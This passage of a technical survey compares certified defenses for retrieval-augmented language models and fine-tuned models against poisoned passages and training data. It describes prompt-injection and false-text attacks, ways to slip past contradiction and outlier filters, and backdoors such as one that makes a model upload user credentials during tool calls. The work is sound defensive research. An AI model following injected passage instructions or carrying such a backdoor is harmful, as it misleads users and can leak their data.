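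The same tests also show that the order of the passages has little influence when the model reads each one separately. Undefended Mistral answered 49% of RealtimeQA questions correctly when the malicious passage came first and 12% when it came last, probably because this model gives more weight to the end of its input. With RobustRAG, the figures were 53% and 55%.

Retrieving 50 passages did not solve the problem of lost information. GPT-4o-mini's clean score for biographies with RobustRAG rose to 65.7, but its accuracy on RealtimeQA fell to 66%. Shen and colleagues also corrupted up to 40% of the 50 passages for Natural Questions, and RobustRAG's accuracy fell much faster than their own method's. This is to be expected if they kept β at 3, because three malicious answers can then put a new word on the list however many passages are clean. Their method and two later ones, *PRA-RAG* (2026)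 and *RAGSentinel* (2026), are designed to preserve more of the text by using the passages' rank or their agreement with one another.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that RobustRAG's model still reads each malicious passage in its original form. This does not affect the certificate, which allows for any answer from that passage. But if the model can also take actions, an instruction in the passage to send an email or run a program could take effect before RobustRAG combines the answers.

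### Questions that need several passages

RobustRAG works best when several passages each contain the complete answer. Some questions require facts from different passages. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, the model may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the director's birthplace. Given either passage alone, the model answers "I don't know" or guesses. A malicious passage that states a birthplace for the film's director may then be the only one that answers the question directly.

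Choudhary and colleagues tested this with HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining passages. In every setting, attacks succeeded more often against RobustRAG's keyword rule than against the researchers' own defense. Their defense, which has no certificate, removes passages that receive an unusually large share of the model's attention and lets the model read the rest together.

Applying their filter before counting keywords gave better results than counting keywords alone in all 18 settings they tried, but RobustRAG's certificate does not automatically cover the combination. The filter compares all the passages with one another, so a malicious passage could cause it to remove a clean one. A certificate for the combination would have to count that clean passage as lost too.

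Larger groups help with such questions only if the necessary passages are in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, for example by first asking who directed the film and then searching for that person's birthplace. They have not tested this, and it would make the guarantee harder to obtain. Because the second search depends on the first answer, both answers have to withstand the attack, and the attacker can plant passages in both sets of search results. If RobustRAG could certify half of the answers at each step, and the two steps were independent, only a quarter of the two-step questions would have a certified answer.

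## Retrieved passages: later defenses that use rank and agreement

RobustRAG's certificate depends on isolating the passages from one another. This isolation loses detail in long texts, makes it harder to answer questions that need several passages, and slows the system down. Later defenses use the passages' search rank or their agreement with one another to decide which to trust, then let the model use the trusted passages together.

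This recovers much of the lost detail, but it makes the guarantee harder to prove. If a malicious passage survives the selection, the model processes it together with the clean ones, and nothing limits its effect on the answer. The newer proofs therefore need assumptions about how well the selection works, whereas RobustRAG's certificate needs only a limit on the number of malicious passages.

### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set without contradictions

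Shen and colleagues published ReliabilityRAG in September 2025. As in RobustRAG, the language model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system drops passages that lead to "I don't know". A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. If the model's estimated probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5, the system links the two passages in a graph.

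Next, the system finds the largest set of passages with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets tie, it compares them from the top rank down and takes the one with the higher-ranked passages. The model then answers the question again from the full text of the passages in that set. Finding the largest set takes exponential time in general, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

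Suppose five passages answer the question of where the World Meteorological Organization has its headquarters, and the last two are malicious.

| Rank | Answer from this passage alone | Contradicts the answers from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switzerland | 4 |
| 2 | Switzerland | 4 |
| 3 | Geneva | 4 and 5 |
| 4 (malicious) | Paris | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| 5 (malicious) | Zurich | 3 and 4 |

Two sets tie for largest, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, as in Shen and colleagues' example. The system picks {1, 2, 3} because passage 3 ranks above passage 5, and the model answers "Geneva". If the malicious Zurich passage ranked third and the Geneva passage fifth, the same rule would select the set containing the Zurich passage. Preferring high ranks helps only if attackers find it hard to reach the top of the search results. Shen and colleagues consider this realistic because search engines have fought manipulation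 for more than two decades.

### What the theorem assumes about the contradiction detector

Under the main theorem, if at most a fifth of the passages are malicious, the probability that the largest set contains none of them approaches 1 as the list grows. This result concerns only the selected passages and does not guarantee a correct answer. The malicious passages may have any ranks, so the proof does not use the preference for high ranks.

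The proof does rely heavily on the contradiction detector. Let c be the number of clean passages. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the chance of a false alarm between two clean answers, and $\varepsilon_2$ the chance that the detector misses a contradiction between a clean answer and a malicious one. The theorem requires

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{c}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)c - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,c},$$

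where μ is a constant below 1/2, δ is a small positive constant and e is about 2.718. With 16 clean passages, four malicious ones and μ = 1/4, the false-alarm rate must be below 1.6% and the miss rate below about 25%.

Each false alarm removes at most one passage from the largest clean set. If there are at most μc false alarms, here four, a clean set of at least 12 passages remains. For a single malicious passage to get into a set of that size, the detector must miss its contradictions with 11 clean passages. If the detector misses each contradiction independently with a probability of 20%, the chance of missing all 11 is about one in 49 million. Allowing for every possible choice of the malicious passage and the 11 clean ones raises the risk to about 0.04%.

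However, an attacker can make the misses strongly correlated. The answer "Geneva or Paris" may not register as a contradiction of "Geneva" or of "Switzerland", and a passage with no links belongs to every largest set. An attacker could also write a passage that produces the right answer when the model reads it alone but includes an instruction that applies only when other passages are present.

In *RADAR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested their own defense against the "A or B" attack, which they credit to Shen and colleagues. The defense uses the same kind of contradiction detector, and the attack raised its rate of wrong answers by at most three percentage points. So an ambiguous passage may do little harm even when it gets through, but the theorem does not cover such passages.

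False alarms are a problem for the theorem even without a clever attacker. In the example with 20 passages, the proof's upper bound on the chance of too many false alarms is 54%. The actual chance under the same assumptions is about 4%, so the bound is very loose. Bringing the bound below 1% with μ = 1/4 would take about 140 passages and a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. The detector that Shen and colleagues used classifies about 91% of sentence pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores also count confusions that do not involve contradictions, so they do not show whether the detector meets the theorem's conditions.

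Simulations show more clearly how the method behaves on short lists. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. Malicious passages almost never appeared in a largest set until they numbered more than about three in ten passages, or seven in 20. These simulations also assumed independent errors. With a perfect detector, the largest set contains all the clean passages and no others whenever clean passages are in the majority.

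### Sampling from a long list

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw small samples of passages and look for contradictions among the answers they produce. In their experiments with 50 passages, they drew 20 pairs with replacement, giving each passage 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The model answered once from each pair, so the method needed 20 answers instead of 50.

Rank matters in this version's theorem. If the malicious passages have a combined weight of η, a pair is clean with probability $(1-\eta)^2$. The table applies the theorem to the weights used in the experiments. The last column gives a lower bound on the chance that at least half of the 20 pairs are clean.

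| Ranks of the malicious passages | Combined weight | Chance that a pair is clean | Bound for a clean half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 80.9% | 97.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 19.1% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 27.2% | 52.9% | 3.4% |
| 26 to 50 | 6.7% | 87.1% | 99.6% |

An attacker who controls all 25 passages in the lower half of the list has less influence than one who controls only the top passage. This is an advantage over RobustRAG, which weights every passage equally, as long as the search engine keeps attackers' passages away from the top.

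The bound is weaker than it looks, however, because having half the samples clean is enough only if the detector is perfect. The theorem for an imperfect detector allows at most a fifth of the samples to be corrupted. One malicious passage in first place corrupts 19.1% of the pairs on average, so staying within that limit with 95% probability would take about 18,000 pairs. The 97.9% in Shen and colleagues' worked example is calculated with the limit of one half.

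### ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG compared

The next table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, either without an attack or with a prompt injection in the first or last passage. RobustRAG used its keyword rule. The figures are accuracy in percent for the two question sets and a judge's score out of 100 for biographies.

| Task | Method | No attack | Attack in first place | Attack in last place |
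|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 71.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG did best on biographies, where it scored almost as high as the 81.0 that the undefended system scored without an attack. For short answers, its lead shrank to about two points when the attacker controlled the top-ranked passage.

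In the sampling version, the effect of an attack also depended on the malicious passage's rank. With 50 passages and no attack, GPT-4o-mini answered 77% of RealtimeQA questions and 68.6% of Natural Questions correctly. A malicious passage ranked first lowered these figures to 69% and 60.8%, while one ranked last changed neither. The last passage has so little weight that the chance of drawing it at all in 20 pairs is only 2%.

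Chen and colleagues compared both defenses with RADAR in May 2026, using a DeepSeek model. RADAR scores each passage by its rank and by how far its answer agrees with or contradicts the others. It then computes exactly which division into trusted and untrusted passages best fits those scores, but it has no certificate against attacks. The table gives accuracy on RealtimeQA with ten passages, followed by the attack success rate in parentheses.

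| Attack | Undefended | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| Prompt injection, first place | 25% (74%) | 64% (7%) | 69% (15%) | 69% (11%) |
| Prompt injection, last place | 59% (28%) | 69% (4%) | 74% (6%) | 75% (5%) |
| False text, first place | 38% (57%) | 62% (13%) | 70% (14%) | 70% (11%) |
| False text, last place | 58% (35%) | 70% (5%) | 75% (6%) | 75% (6%) |

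ReliabilityRAG was more accurate than RobustRAG in every row, but it gave the attacker's answer more often, and about twice as often when a prompt injection came first. This can happen because when RobustRAG fails to give the correct answer, it tends not to give the attacker's either.

Chen and colleagues also built a test of 500 questions whose correct answers change over time, with fresh search results and fresh attacks at each step. One way to apply the older defenses is to add the new results to the top of the existing list. With prompt injections in first place, ReliabilityRAG then fell to 53.6% accuracy with 42.7% attack success, while RobustRAG had 61.3% and 18.6%. RADAR, which stores only its previous answer, had 63.6% and 17.9%. ReliabilityRAG did slightly better than RobustRAG again when the injections ranked 25th or 50th, so whether favoring high ranks helps depends on where the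 injections rank.

### PRA-RAG: a bound on an angle

*PRA-RAG*, published in July 2026, works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With eight retrieved passages, it forms all 56 subsets of three and joins the three embeddings in each subset into one vector. It measures the distance between two subsets by the angle between their vectors. It then picks the subset with the smallest radius that includes more than half of all subsets. It averages the three embeddings in that subset, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the result to the language model.

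One poisoned passage appears in 21 of the 56 subsets, which leaves 35 clean ones, a majority. Two poisoned passages leave only 20. The default setting therefore tolerates one poisoned passage. With 12 passages, the limit would be two, and with 16 or 20, three. Some experiments exceeded this limit. When four of 20 passages were poisoned, the attack succeeded in at most 3% of cases, but the guarantee did not apply.

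Suppose that, after any permitted attack, more than half of the subsets are still within a radius R of the original choice. The method picks the center with the smallest radius that covers more than half of the subsets, so the new choice also has more than half of them within R. Two majorities must share at least one subset, so the old and new choices are at most 2R apart. The program searches only among the existing subsets for its center, and this approximation raises the bound to 3R. The bound holds regardless of the wording of the poisoned passages or their embeddings.

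The result is a wide limit on how far an intermediate vector can move. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the average certified angle was 70 degrees with one poisoned passage and 45 degrees with none. For Vicuna 7B, an older open model, it reached 134 degrees on HotpotQA, out of a possible 180. No theorem connects such an angle to the answer. Two sentences that name different cities can have very similar embeddings, so even a small shift could change the answer. In addition, the proof applies to the joined vector of the chosen subset, but the model receives the weighted average.

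The stronger claim that the chosen subset contains no poisoned passage also requires that most clean subsets lie close together and that every subset with a poisoned passage lies outside that cluster. The main text says the method does not require strict separation, but the appendix assumes it. An attacker could easily violate this assumption by copying a clean passage and changing one name.

Larger lists have too many subsets to compare, so the program samples 200 of them. The appendix proves that the sampled radius is unlikely to be larger than the true one. A safety guarantee needs proof that it is unlikely to be smaller, because a radius that is too small understates how far the vector could move. The experiments found only small differences, but they don't prove this.

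The next table compares PRA-RAG with RobustRAG's keyword rule when one of eight passages is false. The attack, PoisonedRAG, generates false passages designed to rank highly for a chosen question and support a wrong answer. The MS-MARCO dataset contains questions people typed into Bing. The attack success rate is in parentheses.

| Model and dataset | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 66% (9%) | 62% (1%) |
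| Mistral, MS-MARCO | 66% (12%) | 63% (1%) |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 56% (24%) | 37% (3%) |
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 40% (8%) | 49% (1%) |
| Vicuna, MS-MARCO | 40% (7%) | 68% (1%) |
| Vicuna, HotpotQA | 31% (10%) | 49% (0%) |

PRA-RAG almost eliminated the attacker's answers, but RobustRAG was more accurate with Mistral on all three datasets. PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question, compared with about 27 for RobustRAG. Without sampling, PRA-RAG took more than a minute with 16 passages.

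The newest model in the PRA-RAG tests was GPT-5-mini, which the researchers did not run with RobustRAG. With PRA-RAG, its accuracy on Natural Questions was between 47% and 55% under four attacks, which succeeded at most 4% of the time. Since GPT-5-mini accepts only text, Llama 3 8B first turned the averaged embedding back into words. None of the four attacks targeted the aggregation method. PRA-RAG is mainly meant to defend against false text, not prompt injection.

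### RAGSentinel: looking for geometric outliers

*RAGSentinel*, published in August 2026, tries to identify malicious passages by their effect on a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors. The encoder reads the question alone and then with each passage. The difference between the two internal vectors shows how that passage changes the encoder's state. The method keeps the most responsive dimensions of these difference vectors and caps the length of unusually long ones. It then subtracts the average vector from each to remove what the passages have in common, leaving a residual for each passage.

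The method then finds the residuals' geometric median, a robust center. It scores each passage by combining its angular distance from this center with its average distance from its nearest neighbors. It drops passages with high scores and passes the best half of the list, or five passages out of ten, to the language model. This takes 11 runs of the encoder but only one call to the language model.

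The theorem guarantees that all the selected passages are clean if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are malicious, the clean residuals form a tight cluster away from zero, and every malicious residual points in a clearly different direction from every clean one. The answer can still be wrong, because clean passages can be irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, about which station broadcast a television episode, the most trusted passage described an educational video about teenage love.

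The second condition is very demanding because the subtraction step makes all the residuals add up to zero. With one malicious passage among ten, the nine clean residuals must cancel out the malicious one, so their center is only a ninth as far from zero as the malicious residual. The theorem requires that center to be farther from zero than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two clean residuals. The malicious residual must therefore be more than 11 times as long as that distance, so the clean passages must affect the encoder in almost exactly the same way.

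The paper does not measure whether real passages meet these conditions, but its three worked examples allow a partial check. Under the theorem's conditions, every malicious passage would score higher than every clean one. In an example about withdrawals from retirement accounts, however, one clean passage scored 1.954 and one malicious passage 1.838. In a second example, the malicious passages do score higher, but by less than the theorem requires. The filter removed the malicious passages in all three examples, so it can work where the theorem does not apply. The highest score is 3.958, although the published formula cannot give more than 2, so the program evidently calculates scores differently.

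The method is far from guaranteeing protection whenever malicious passages are a minority. In the experiments, averaged over three datasets, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 6% of cases with one malicious passage among ten, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four.

RAGSentinel compares well with RobustRAG when only one retrieved passage is malicious. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 model, with attack success in parentheses.

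| Dataset | RobustRAG, no attack | RAGSentinel, no attack | RobustRAG, PoisonedRAG | RAGSentinel, PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63% | 63% | 58% (18%) | 65% (6%) |
| HotpotQA | 55% | 69% | 54% (34%) | 64% (11%) |
| MS-MARCO | 76% | 74% | 72% (13%) | 73% (9%) |

The largest gain is on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions, but discarding half of the list can also remove a passage needed to answer the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, clean accuracy on HotpotQA was 76% without a defense, 61% with RAGSentinel and 55% with RobustRAG. RAGSentinel took about one second per question on Natural Questions, a third of RobustRAG's time.

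The researchers also tried three adaptive attacks with Mistral. For each question, the attacker generated 50 false passages, ran them through a copy of the filter's preprocessing and planted the one most likely to get past a particular step. RAGSentinel's attack success rate was between 3% and 11%. RobustRAG's rate on the same passages was 28–30% on HotpotQA and 12–15% on Natural Questions, but only 3–4% on MS-MARCO, where RobustRAG was also more accurate. An attacker who optimized the text directly against the encoder, instead of choosing among 50 ready-made passages, might do better.

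### RAGPart: splitting documents before the search

All of these defenses fail if too many malicious passages reach the retrieved list. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, December 2025) therefore moves partitioning into the retriever. Its RAGPart method cuts each document into fragments and computes an embedding for each one. It then averages the embeddings in every combination of, for example, three fragments out of five, which gives ten versions of each document and ten separate searches. The documents that appear most often in the ten result lists go to the language model.

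Suppose an attacker has poisoned two of a document's five fragments to make it rank highly. Nine of the ten three-fragment combinations contain at least one poisoned fragment, so an ordinary majority argument fails. But only three contain both, and Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one poisoned fragment does no harm once the method averages it with two clean ones. On that assumption, the attacker influences only three of the ten searches, and the other seven outvote them.

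The paper proves this counting condition but not the assumption behind it. If the two clean fragments each have a similarity of 0.2 to the question, and a document needs an average above 0.4 to appear in the results, one poisoned fragment with a similarity above 0.8 will get the document in. Averaging makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Pathmanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that the usual majority guarantee no longer holds when the search returns several documents, because a malicious document can take a lower place without ranking first in most lists. Returning only one document would restore the guarantee but make the search much less useful.

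An attacker who writes a whole document can also make every fragment relevant. For example, a page that says the capital of France is Berlin matches a question about the capital of France, and the researchers accept that no defense at the retrieval stage can stop such a page. RAGPart therefore provides no certificate for an individual question or its answer.

In experiments with four retrievers and four kinds of attack, RAGPart consistently made poisoned documents less likely to appear in the search results. The experiments measured which documents the search found, not the language model's answers, so they cannot be compared directly with RobustRAG's results. RAGPart needs no extra calls to the language model and could run before RobustRAG. That might reduce the number of malicious passages that reach RobustRAG, but it would not raise the number RobustRAG can certify against.

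### Ranking the guarantees

The table lists the guarantees from the weakest assumptions to the strongest. Every guarantee also requires a limit on the number of malicious items.

| Method | What the proof covers | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Quality of the final answer | None about the malicious text |
| PRA-RAG | Movement of an intermediate vector | None for the vector, but clear separation for a clean selection |
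| ReliabilityRAG | No malicious passage selected, with high probability | Few detector errors, all independent |
| RAGSentinel | No malicious passage selected | Tightly clustered clean passages, with every malicious one clearly apart |
| RAGPart | No malicious document retrieved | A single poisoned fragment does no harm in a combination |

RobustRAG comes first because its proof gives a bound on the answer whatever the malicious passages contain. PRA-RAG comes second because its vector bound also holds for any malicious text, but it is the least informative result in the table for judging whether an answer is safe.

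ReliabilityRAG ranks above RAGSentinel because ReliabilityRAG's theorem tolerates some detector errors, and researchers can measure those error rates on test data. RAGSentinel's theorem requires every malicious passage to be separated from every clean one, and some of the paper's own examples do not meet the theorem's conditions. An attacker can target ReliabilityRAG's assumption with an ambiguous answer, or RAGSentinel's with a passage that resembles the clean ones.

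RAGPart comes last because it assumes that averaging makes a poisoned fragment harmless, which is what an attacker would try to prevent. Its proof also doesn't cover malicious documents whose fragments are all relevant to the question, and these are the easiest kind to write.

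## Language models trained on poisoned data: certifying generated text

A malicious training example changes the model itself, so it can influence the answer to any later question, whereas a malicious passage affects only the questions that retrieve it. The operator can delete the passage, but deleting the training example has no effect until the operator retrains the model. Answering from each passage separately does not help, because the same corrupted model produces every answer. The defender has to split the data before training, as in Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA).

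Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, which gives it general abilities. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to teach it a task, such as calling software tools. Many developers also use preference data, in which each example consists of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and that an attacker could be among them.

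*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026) extends DPA to these later stages. The corruption unit is one fine-tuning example or one preference pair. The defender divides the examples into parts, trains a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each part, and has the copies vote on the text. The proof takes the pretrained model as given, so it does not cover poison in the pretraining data. As with DPA, an operator could compute the certificates for live answers.

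### Unchanged text and harmful text

The paper defines two guarantees. An output is stable against r changes to the training data if no such changes can alter any of its tokens. It is valid against r changes if no such changes can turn it into a harmful output that the defender specified in advance.

Whether the defender needs stability or validity depends on the text. In laboratory instructions, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 could ruin the experiment, so the defender wants stability. In cleaning advice, the reply can begin with "You" or "To", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Validity is enough for this, and it is easier to guarantee.

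DPA's vote-margin formula works without modification for the stability of a single token, with the tokens in the model's vocabulary as the labels. The formula is also safe for validity, but it is too pessimistic because it calculates how many corruptions could make the winner lose to any other token, while the attacker needs one particular token to win.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of the reply to a dangerous request. Nine vote for "Sorry", eight for "I" and three for "Unfortunately". None vote for "Sure", which would begin a harmful answer and loses all ties. The table shows the attacker's best results.

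| Corrupted models | "Sorry" | "I" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 | "Sorry" |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 | "I" |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | "Sorry", on the tie-break |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | "Sure" |

One corruption changes the first word, so the certified size for stability is 0. Making the model begin with "Sure" takes seven corruptions, so the certified size for validity is 6.

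### Targeted Partition Aggregation

The paper's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), calculates this minimum poisoning budget. It moves votes from the leading token to the target until the leader is level with the second token. It then takes votes from both, and from the third token too once they are level with it, and continues this way until the target is ahead. No other order moves fewer votes, because taking a vote from a token that is not in the lead does not lower the count the target has to beat.

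The result should equal the smallest attack size at which COPA's test for possible actions, applied to tokens instead of actions, counts the target as possible. For a single vote, TPA's contribution is therefore to apply a known solution to text.

The paper's formula for the budget differs from that test because it adds the target's existing votes, so it gives the number of votes the target ends up with instead of the number it has to gain. If 12 models choose "Sorry" and 8 choose "Sure", three corruptions are enough to reverse the result, but the formula gives 10. The error disappears when no model votes for the target. If the program behind the experiments uses the formula as printed, some certificates are too large.

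### From one token to a whole answer

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If an attack changes the third token, all the models continue from a different text, and the votes counted after the original third token no longer apply. As with COPA's action certificates, the defender can combine the guarantees for successive tokens, but the guarantee for the whole passage is only as strong as the one for its least stable token. The models in the experiments also choose their tokens with some randomness, so the defender has to fix the random seeds for generation as well as for training.

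To certify validity, the defender feeds the models the prompt and the beginning of the harmful text, and TPA calculates how much poisoning is needed to make the next harmful token win the vote. The defender repeats this at every position and uses the lowest result as the bound. This is stricter than necessary for ruling out a complete phrase. To produce all of "mix bleach with ammonia", the attacker has to win the vote at every token, so the highest result would also be a valid bound. The lowest is appropriate if an attacker can supply the beginning of the harmful answer by other means.

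Both bounds cover only one exact wording in one place. A certificate against a reply that begins "Mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "Combine ammonia and bleach", or the same words after a harmless opening sentence that the attacker has also changed. A defender could test many wordings but not all of them.

Voting on every token is slow because all the models must wait for each result before continuing. (RobustRAG's decoding rule also combines predictions token by token, but for only about ten passages.) In the paper's alternative, each model writes a phrase of several tokens on its own, and the models then vote on complete phrases. The certificates for a single vote still apply, with phrases as the labels. Votes scatter over more wordings as phrases get longer, and a vote on whole sentences or answers may leave no margin.

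Phrases of five tokens gave validity guarantees similar to those for single tokens, with about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones. The models tended to fall back on standard refusals, which are easy to agree on. The researchers add that small parts strengthen this tendency, so a high certified size may partly reflect uninformative answers.

### Tool calling with 500 parts

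The largest experiment used 50,000 examples of requests and the tool calls that answer them, covering 150 tools. The researchers divided the examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a copy of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on each part. They used LoRA, which adds a few trainable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They counted a call as correct if it chose the right tool, and treated every other tool as harmful.

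| Training | Correct tool | Median minimum budget | Time per request on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| Last three layers | 54% | 163 examples | about 25 seconds |
| All layers | 67% | 249 examples | 150 seconds |

For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to alter the choice of tool. With 500 parts, the certificate can cover at most about 250 changes, so nearly all 500 models must have chosen the same tool. Photograph classifiers trained on such small parts barely agree. The models here all start from the same pretrained model and need only a little more training. Similarly, the base models in DPA's label-flip variant share features learned from trusted images.

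A third of the calls still used the wrong tool, and the median budget includes those calls. The comparison also has no baseline model trained on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much splitting the data reduces accuracy.

This experiment does not test TPA's main advantage because it counts every other tool as harmful. The attacker can then pick the easiest one, the runner-up, so the minimum budget is the same as DPA's. TPA would give a larger budget if only a few tools were dangerous, such as one that deletes files.

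The researchers trained and deployed the 500 copies in under two hours on a single graphics processor. Answering is more computationally demanding, and the response time would return to 0.3 seconds only with enough hardware to run all the copies in parallel.

### Preference alignment with 20 parts

For alignment, the researchers used a public dataset of human preferences between helpful and harmless responses. They divided it into 20 parts and trained three models with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. With 20 parts, no certificate can cover more than about ten changes.

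The next table gives the share of prompts for which the first token (a word or word fragment) of the reply is certified. Under the run-off rule, every model votes again between the two leading tokens, so models that first voted for other tokens can still widen the margin.

| Model | Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Stable, plain vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
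| OLMo 1B | Stable, run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 1B | Not the harmful token | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stable, plain vote | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stable, run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Not the harmful token | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | Stable, plain vote | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | Stable, run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% |
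| Qwen 1.5 4B | Not the harmful token | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

At five changes, TPA certifies almost every prompt against the harmful token, while the plain vote certifies only about half to two thirds of prompts as unchanged. The run-off rule certifies nearly as many prompts as TPA at five changes and more at nine, even though it certifies stability, which is a stronger guarantee than excluding the harmful token. Combining a run-off with a targeted certificate might therefore improve on both.

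The first token matters because many attacks work by replacing the start of a refusal with the start of an agreement. Guarantees for longer passages are much weaker. Against one change, the plain vote certified the first six tokens on average and the run-off rule the first eight, both shorter than a typical sentence. Against five changes, the run-off rule certified three to five tokens. For validity, the average certified length was 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine against nine changes. These figures don't measure whether the ensembles' answers were as helpful as a single model's.

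The researchers also computed collective certificates, which limit how many of 100 prompts a single attack can corrupt. For Gemma, these certified 95.5% of first tokens against nine changes, compared with 26.2% for separate certificates. That gap is too large to be right. According to the separate certificates, corrupting seven models is enough to force the harmful token on 34% of the prompts. An attacker who corrupted nine of the 20 models at random would succeed on at least roughly three quarters of those prompts, because nine votes for the harmful token usually outnumber the votes the leading token keeps from the other 11 models. One attack could therefore corrupt about a quarter of all prompts, while the collective certificate allows for less than 5%.

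A misprint in the optimization problem may explain this. As published, the problem lets an attacker exploit only the models that already vote for the harmful token, the opposite of what the accompanying text describes. The same mistake in the program would make almost every prompt look safe.

### A test with a real attack

The researchers also poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" With the more random of two sampling settings, the attack added the subject to 48.9% of OLMo's answers when they came from a single model trained on all the data, and to 5.7% when 20 models voted. Voting lowered the attack's success rate for all three models and all four subjects.

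The certificate cannot explain this result, because poisoning on that scale almost certainly reaches all 20 parts. Shorter training may explain some of it. To keep the total equal, the researchers trained each of the 20 models for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. A model trained for a twentieth of the steps may learn the backdoor less well, even without voting. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps would have separated the effect of shorter training from the effect of voting.

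### How many poisoned examples implant a behavior

Whether a certified size of 9 or 248 is large depends on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues measured that number for both pretraining and fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of training, 100 were enough but 20 were not. Lower learning rates required more poisoned examples.

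Backdoors that make a model take an action seem to need more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B to upload the user's credentials alongside the requested tool call once the system date reached 2026. They counted a backdoor as reliable if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. In 161 training runs, the backdoor was never reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, though smaller numbers may still have had some effect. It was usually reliable from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs on the same mixture of data with different random seeds had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

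The alignment certificates cover nine changes, far fewer than any of these attacks needed. The tool-calling certificate is more useful. For the median request, it would cover an attack with 100 poisoned examples, but not one with 750. If the defender assigned examples to the 500 parts by hashing, 750 poisoned examples would reach about 390 parts, well over half.

Such an attack might still fail to change the outcome of the vote. Each affected model would have only one or two poisoned examples among its 100, and the certificate assumes that a single one gives the attacker complete control of the model. Pallakonda and colleagues' results suggest that one or two would rarely be enough to corrupt it. However, they always trained with at least 795 clean examples, and a model trained on only 100 examples may be easier to corrupt. Measuring how many poisoned examples it takes to change one base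 model's vote would show how pessimistic the certificate is. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have calculated this for label flips in idealized classifiers, but not for text.

Poison in the pretraining data bypasses the defense. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then put them through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) still ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that mentioned a certain kind of file path. When 0.0005% of the text was poisoned (about 2,500 documents) and the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 1.4%.

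In the tool-calling defense, all 500 copies would inherit such a backdoor from the pretrained model and could all vote for the attacker's command, even if every fine-tuning example were clean. To certify against even the 250 documents that made models output gibberish in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, a defender would have to pretrain at least 500 models on separate parts of the corpus, which nobody could afford for a large model.

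### Alternatives to voting on tokens

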